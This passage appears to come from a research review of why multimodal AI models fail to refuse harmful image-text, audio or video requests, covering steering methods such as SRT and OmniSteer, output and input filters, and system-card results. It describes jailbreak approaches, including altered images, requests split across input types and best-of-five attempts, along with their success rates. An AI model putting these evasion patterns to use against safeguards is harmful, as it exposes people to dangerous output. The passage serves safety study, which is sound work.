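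The team read 200 of the model's unsafe answers to see why they failed. In 37% of them, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous part of the image. In one SIUO case, a user wanted to ask a friend to play a piano duet with both hands, and the model wrote a cheerful invitation even though the photo suggested that the friend might not be able to. In the other 63% of answers, the model responded to the risky content but did not treat it as a risk, so better vision alone would not fix most of the failures. When a user planned to eat 1,000 burgers in 24 hours, for example, it wrote an enthusiastic announcement.

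Their method, safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), changes the model's internal vectors while it processes a request:

1. It collects openly harmful text requests that the model refuses and dangerous image-text pairs that it fails to refuse. At each layer, it subtracts the average vector for the missed pairs from the average vector for the refused requests. The result is a direction that leads from missing a danger towards refusing it.
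2. It adds each direction to the model's vectors and measures how much the tendency to refuse rises. It selects the direction with the largest value of G = (rise on dangerous pairs) − (rise on harmless pairs).
3. It refines this direction by training, without changing the model itself. The training preserves the direction's effect on dangerous pairs and reduces its effect on harmless ones, both in later layers and in the model's output.
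4. When the model is in use, it adds the refined direction at the selected layer.

Step 2 matters because many directions make the model refuse everything. The most selective directions were just before the layers that most strongly control refusal. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, the most selective direction was at layer 16, while the refusal layers were mainly 19 to 30. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as an early awareness of risk rather than the refusal itself.

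The table shows the results on SIUO.

| Model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Safe and helpful before | Safe and helpful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7% | 19.8% | 38.2% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.5% | 24.7% | 41.3% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% | 23.4% | 33.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59.9% | 20.1% | 38.9% | 65.1% |

These are large gains. The best of four earlier methods that also avoid retraining left Qwen3-VL-8B with 41.9% unsafe answers. SRT also increased the share of answers that were both safe and helpful, so it does more than produce bare refusals. The safety rate and the combined rate must come from separate runs or judgements, though, because before SRT, Gemma-3-12B gave safe answers in only 31.1% of cases but safe and helpful answers in 33.7%.

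The evidence that SRT leaves ordinary use unaffected is weaker. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MM-Vet, a general test, rose from 64.4 to 65.0, but the team had used all of that test's questions as the harmless examples when creating the direction. Scores fell only slightly on two other general tests that were independent of the training. None of these tests focuses on harmless requests that look dangerous, where over-refusal is most likely.

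Some models are also less safe with the refined direction than with the unrefined one. With the unrefined direction, 11.4% of Gemma-3-12B's answers on SIUO were unsafe, about half the rate with the refined one. But the unrefined direction lowered its MM-Vet score from 62.8 to 56.0, while with the refined one it scored 62.3.

SRT was much less effective on HoliSafe's pairs of unsafe images and harmless-looking requests. The attack success rate on these pairs fell from 92.5% to 64.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 96.7% to 64.6% for Gemma-3-12B. The method also depends on the model already refusing openly harmful text. If the model doesn't do so reliably, there may be no useful safety signal to transfer.

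## Refusal when a harmful request arrives in an altered form

A model can also fail to refuse an openly harmful request that arrives in an unusual form, even though it would usually refuse the same request if the user typed it. In SIUO, the benchmark of harmless images and requests, the difficulty was noticing the danger.

A common explanation is that models learn to understand a wider range of inputs than they learn to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called this mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of language models. Pretraining covers a wide variety of text and images, while safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in common forms. A model can therefore understand an input that differs too much from the safety examples to trigger a refusal. In *Jailbreak in pieces* (2024), Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh introduced compositional attacks on multimodal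 models, which combined images and text to get past refusals.

An attack succeeds only if the model understands the request and does not refuse it:

P(success) = P(understands) · P(does not refuse, given that it understands)

The invented numbers below show what the hypothesis predicts as someone alters a request more and more.

| Alteration | Understands | Refuses when it understands | Fulfils the request |
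|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |
| Mild | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| Strong | 20% | 40% | 12% |

The attack success rate rises and then falls as the request is altered more heavily. The model mostly refuses the plain request in the first row and mostly misunderstands the heavily altered one in the last, so both rates are low. An attack success rate alone therefore cannot show whether a model's refusals work, and a model that gets better at understanding altered requests could become less safe.

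### Mild and strong alterations

In *Why does weak-OOD help?* (November 2025), Zhou, Peng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Doubao-1.6 against three published attacks that use altered images. Each attack worked better as the alteration increased, up to a point, and then worked less well. Their explanation is that mild alteration weakens refusal much more than it weakens recognition of harmful intent, while strong alteration damages both.

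To test this, they selected 100 harmful inputs that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had refused, altered each one ten times, and calculated two scores from the model's internal vectors:

- **Recognising intent:** the cosine similarity between the vector for the original input and the vector for the altered one.
- **Refusing:** the similarity between the model's vector, converted into scores for possible next words, and 50 words typical of refusals.

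Both scores are averages over all layers. With mild alteration, the refusal score dropped sharply while the intent score declined gradually.

Some of the drop in refusal would have happened anyway, because the team kept only inputs that the model had refused. Suppose a model refuses each of a set of requests 80% of the time, at random. If only the requests it refuses on the first try are kept, their refusal rate will fall from 100% on that try to about 80% on the next, even with no alteration. Even if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a small alteration can change its response to a borderline input from refusal to compliance, and none of the selected inputs can change the other way. Choosing the inputs in one run and measuring the baseline in another would remove the random part of this effect. A further test with a trivial alteration would show how much of the rest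 comes from borderline cases.

The intent score is also indirect, because the vectors reflect an input's topic, wording and appearance as well as any harm in it. They could stay similar even if the model no longer detected the harm. The two scores also measure different things, so a steeper fall in one doesn't necessarily mean a greater loss.

It is unclear which score measures harm and which measures refusal. In their theoretical section, Zhou and colleagues write that the last token of the whole input carries information about harm and the last token of the user's instruction about refusal, but they reverse the two positions in their measurements.

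A second experiment avoids most of these problems. The team gave GPT-4o-mini every input in MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of harmful image-text requests, without first selecting the refused ones. They measured how closely the model's key phrases for each image matched the reference phrases, how often it labelled the input harmful when asked, and how often it refused.

| Alteration | Similarity of key phrases | Labelled harmful | Refused |
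|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.243 | 38.8% | 84.1% |
| Mildest | 0.243 | 37.6% | 73.5% |
| Second level | 0.238 | 37.9% | 68.0% |
| Third level | 0.224 | 35.9% | 65.5% |
| Strongest | 0.215 | 34.0% | 63.1% |

The mildest alteration lowered refusal by 10.6 points and barely affected either measure of recognition, which is good evidence for the first half of the explanation. The second half has much weaker support, because even the strongest alteration lowered the share labelled harmful by less than five points. Recognition was weaker but far from destroyed, so something else may explain why strongly altered attacks fail. For example, the model might recognise that a request is harmful but be unable to make out the details needed to fulfil it.

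GPT-4o-mini refused 84% of the unaltered inputs but labelled only 39% of them harmful, so the harm label does not capture everything that leads to a refusal.

### The same request in images and in text

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, ICML 2026) tests this more directly by comparing harmful requests conveyed indirectly through images with equivalent text versions. In one matched set, the attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded for 40.9% of requests through images and 10.7% through text.

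These are best-of-five rates. The team made five attempts at each request and counted a success if any of them worked. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the rate for k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A 20% chance per attempt therefore becomes 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% after five attempts.

On a single attempt, the success rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 15.1% through images and 4.4% through text. If five attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 56% and 20%. The actual best-of-five rates are lower because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others, so repeated attempts often succeed on the same ones. The gap between images and text was 10.7 points on a single attempt and 30.2 points when counting the best of five.

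A best-of-k rate helps judge the risk from someone who keeps trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, applies the same idea in tests with attackers that adapt over several turns, counting the model as passing only if it withstands all n attempts. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would withstand 100 in a row only 37% of the time.

The table shows the matched set for all six models that Azulay and colleagues tested.

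| Model | Text, one attempt | Images, one attempt | Text, best of five | Images, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 15.1% | 10.7% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.8% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 62.9% | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.5% | 62.3% | 84.9% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 8.2% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

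The percentages are consistent with a test of 159 requests. If the test was that size, the best-of-five gap is 48 requests for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, and at most four for any other model.

The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is reversed in another matched set, with 13.8% success through images and 39.6% through text. In that set, text worked better on all five models that had results for both forms. The team attributes this to the images being more ambiguous, and found that models misunderstood them more often. Across all the matched sets, images had the higher best-of-five rate in 11 of 23 comparisons.

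These results support the claim that refusals learned from text do not always carry over to images, but not the stronger claim that images are generally the easier way to get past a model's refusals. The researchers also warn that many of the failed attacks may have failed because of the models' limited visual reasoning rather than safe behaviour, in which case such attacks could become more effective as models improve.

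Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5. Three models judged each answer, and only full compliance counted as a success. All three judges agreed 84.3% of the time, and just 24 of their 624 disagreements were between refusal and compliance.

### A request divided between inputs

In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside omni-modal models, which accept text, images, audio and video. They converted 520 harmful text requests into versions that used a single input type and versions that divided the request between two or three. Each part of a divided request supplies something the others lack, and the parts don't contradict each other, despite the word "conflict" in the title.

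Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of the requests made in a single input type but only about three quarters of those divided between input types. MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused about half of the divided requests. The experiment divided every request that mixed input types and no others, so its results cannot separate the effect of mixing from the effect of dividing. Testing requests divided between two pieces of text would help to distinguish them.

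The team then measured the refusal signal in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. At each layer, they subtracted the average vector for harmless text requests from the average for harmful ones. The result is a direction, v, associated with refusal. For an input with vector h, the strength of the signal is

p = (h − h_harmless) · v / ‖v‖²

where h_harmless is the average for harmless requests. A typical harmless text request scores 0 and a typical harmful one scores 1.

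Scores for harmful requests in a single input type stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. Scores for requests split across input types reached about 0.95 at layer 12, then dropped abruptly and recovered only to about 0.7. A signal of harm therefore seems to form in the model's early layers and then partly fade.

A weaker signal could mean that the refusal vector points in a different direction or that the difference between harmful and harmless inputs has shrunk. The team calculated a separate refusal vector for each combination of inputs and compared it with the one for text. When two input types were combined, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.86 with the text vector and was 0.45 to 0.72 times as long. With a similarity of 0.8 and a relative length of 0.6, for example, the signal along the text direction would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 times as strong as for text. Differences in length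 accounted for 88.3% of the variation, and differences in direction for 9.8%.

This is better evidence than the vector scores from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because Wang and colleagues used all the requests and built their measure from the contrast between harmful and harmless ones. They also intervened on the signal by adding a refusal direction shared by all input types. A small amount raised refusal of divided requests from 78.9% to 92.4%, while acceptance of harmless requests fell only from 95.2% to 93.7%. A larger amount raised refusal to 99.8% but cut acceptance to 46.2%.

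The intervention shows that this signal can control whether the model refuses divided requests. But adding enough of it makes the model refuse harmless requests too, so the result doesn't prove that the original failures happened because the signal shrank.

### When the output is an image

The form of the requested answer also affects whether models refuse. In an earlier experiment, models refused far less often when a harmful question asked for a location in an image instead of a written answer. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 6,802 cases, tests models that can generate both text and images. Many of its cases are designed to test compositional harm. The table shows attack success rates.

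| Output | Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Generate from text | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Image | Edit an image | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Image | Combine images | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Image | Edit over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Text | Respond to text | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Text | Respond to an image | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Text | Respond to an image and text | 12.7% | 36.0% |

GPT-5 produced harmful images at least twice as often as harmful text on every pair of tasks. But the image and text tasks cover different harms, so the gap may arise because the image tasks include more of the harms that models handle badly. For "Gemini 2.5", the comparison is also between two different models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for images and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text.

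When the two commercial systems refused to generate an image, it was always because the system surrounding the model blocked the request. For text, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model itself, so its lower rate for text could reflect refusal training that its image generation lacks.

Some open models show the opposite pattern. OmniGen2 produced harmful output in 17.4% of image-editing conversations and 44.3% of text-only cases. Show-o, an older model, produced no harmful answers when responding to images. The benchmark rates a refusal 0 for risk and a harmless answer 1, and Show-o averaged exactly 1.00, so it must have answered every request harmlessly rather than refusing, probably because it couldn't follow many of them. Its more capable successor, Show-o2, produced harmful answers in 13.2% of cases on the same task. On text-only requests, Show-o2's rate was 54.1%, compared with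 15.5% for Show-o.

Lee and colleagues suggest that part of this increase comes from Show-o2's use of a different language model. Whatever the cause, the comparison is consistent with the warning that better understanding can raise risk if refusal does not improve with it.

### Filters outside the model

An external safety filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs. Checking outputs helps against altered requests because a useful answer usually has to be readable, whatever form the request takes, so the filter does not have to decipher the request.

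Azulay and colleagues tested an output filter with only 0.6 billion parameters. It flagged most of the harmful answers from one of their image attacks and rarely flagged refusals. This is encouraging, but refusals are easy to recognise as safe. A filter also has to let through ordinary answers about sensitive subjects, and an attacker who knows about it could ask for the answer in an altered form too.

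Commercial systems already combine several filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor internal activity in two OpenAI models on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer during generation. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI checks all text and images sent to the image generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tests the generator and filters of ChatGPT Images 2.5 together but counts safe pictures separately from unsafe pictures that the filters blocked, which shows how much of the system's safety depends on the filters.

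A filter that checks inputs has the same generalisation problem as the model it protects. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) built filters for text, images, video and audio by training omni-modal models on more than 210,000 examples, each with a safety label and an explanation written by a larger model. To test transfer, they left one input type out of training at a time and compared the filter's F1 for detecting unsafe content of that type with its F1 when training included it.

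| Input type | Included in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

The reported averages, 81.8 and 79.4, omit audio. With audio, they are 77.5 and 75.8, so leaving out an input type lowered the average by less than two points. The text figures are puzzling, because the fully trained 7-billion-parameter filter scored only 77.2 on text in the main results.

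Even so, the image scores are clear evidence of transfer. The underlying model averaged 56.3 on images before any of this training, and safety training on the other three input types raised the score to 76.8. The underlying model already understood images, so the filter only had to learn what counts as unsafe.

A filter designed for one form of input may not work on another. Llama Guard 3 Vision, an earlier filter, was designed for conversations about images. When Zhu and colleagues gave it images with no conversation, it labelled every one safe. Its F1 score was 0, but its accuracy was between 55.8% and 75.0% because most of the test images were safe.

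The transfer test uses unsafe content in a new input type, which is easier to catch than content that someone has altered or divided to avoid detection. The full training improved accuracy on all three benchmarks that combine text with images, video or audio, while training on labels without explanations reduced accuracy on two. Writing an explanation takes time, which matters if the filter has to finish before the user sees an answer.

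### Training models to refuse in more forms

Developers can also add the missing forms to the model's own safety training. This can work for those forms but can also cause over-refusal, as with Qwen3-VL-8B and harmful location requests.

Wang and colleagues developed a lighter method, OmniSteer, that leaves the original model unchanged. It adds small networks that take the model's vector at selected layers and set how much of the shared refusal direction to add. They trained these networks on harmful and harmless examples presented as text, audio, text with an image, and text with video. Because the amount varies with the input, the method can strengthen refusal of harmful requests without pushing every harmless one towards refusal.

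Across three models and eight datasets, OmniSteer raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 69.9% to 91.2%. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, refusal of harmful requests on HoliSafe's image-text pairs rose from 48.2% to 85.3%, and acceptance of harmless ones stayed at 98.5%. But on a text-only test, the model's acceptance of harmless requests fell from 85.7% to 77.2%.

This training included no combinations of three input types, so those combinations test whether the method generalises. The table shows refusal rates for harmful requests.

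| Model | Inputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Text, image and audio | 52.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Text, video and audio | 53.7% | 100.0% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Text, image and audio | 25.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Text, video and audio | 58.4% | 54.9% |

The method generalised almost perfectly in one model and poorly in the other. Even the near-perfect result is hard to interpret because these tests, like SIUO, contain only harmful requests.

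### Image safety in recent system cards

OpenAI's newest results suggest that its models rarely fail on more straightforward image-text requests. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 99.9% of disallowed image-text requests involving hate, 97.5% of those involving extremism, 98.9% for self-harm and 98.6% for sexual content. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra generally did better, though its rate for hate fell by a statistically insignificant amount.

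These scores cannot show whether refusal is as reliable for images as for text, because the tests have no matched text-only versions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on some text tests, including 94.5% on self-harm, but OpenAI built those tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly.

The GPT-6 Astra card also reports high refusal rates on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so the result is better evidence of generalisation than a test on familiar attacks alone.

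None of these tests estimates how often harmful requests succeed in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated this for GPT-5.6 Sol by having the model generate new final responses to a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, but excluded multimodal conversations.
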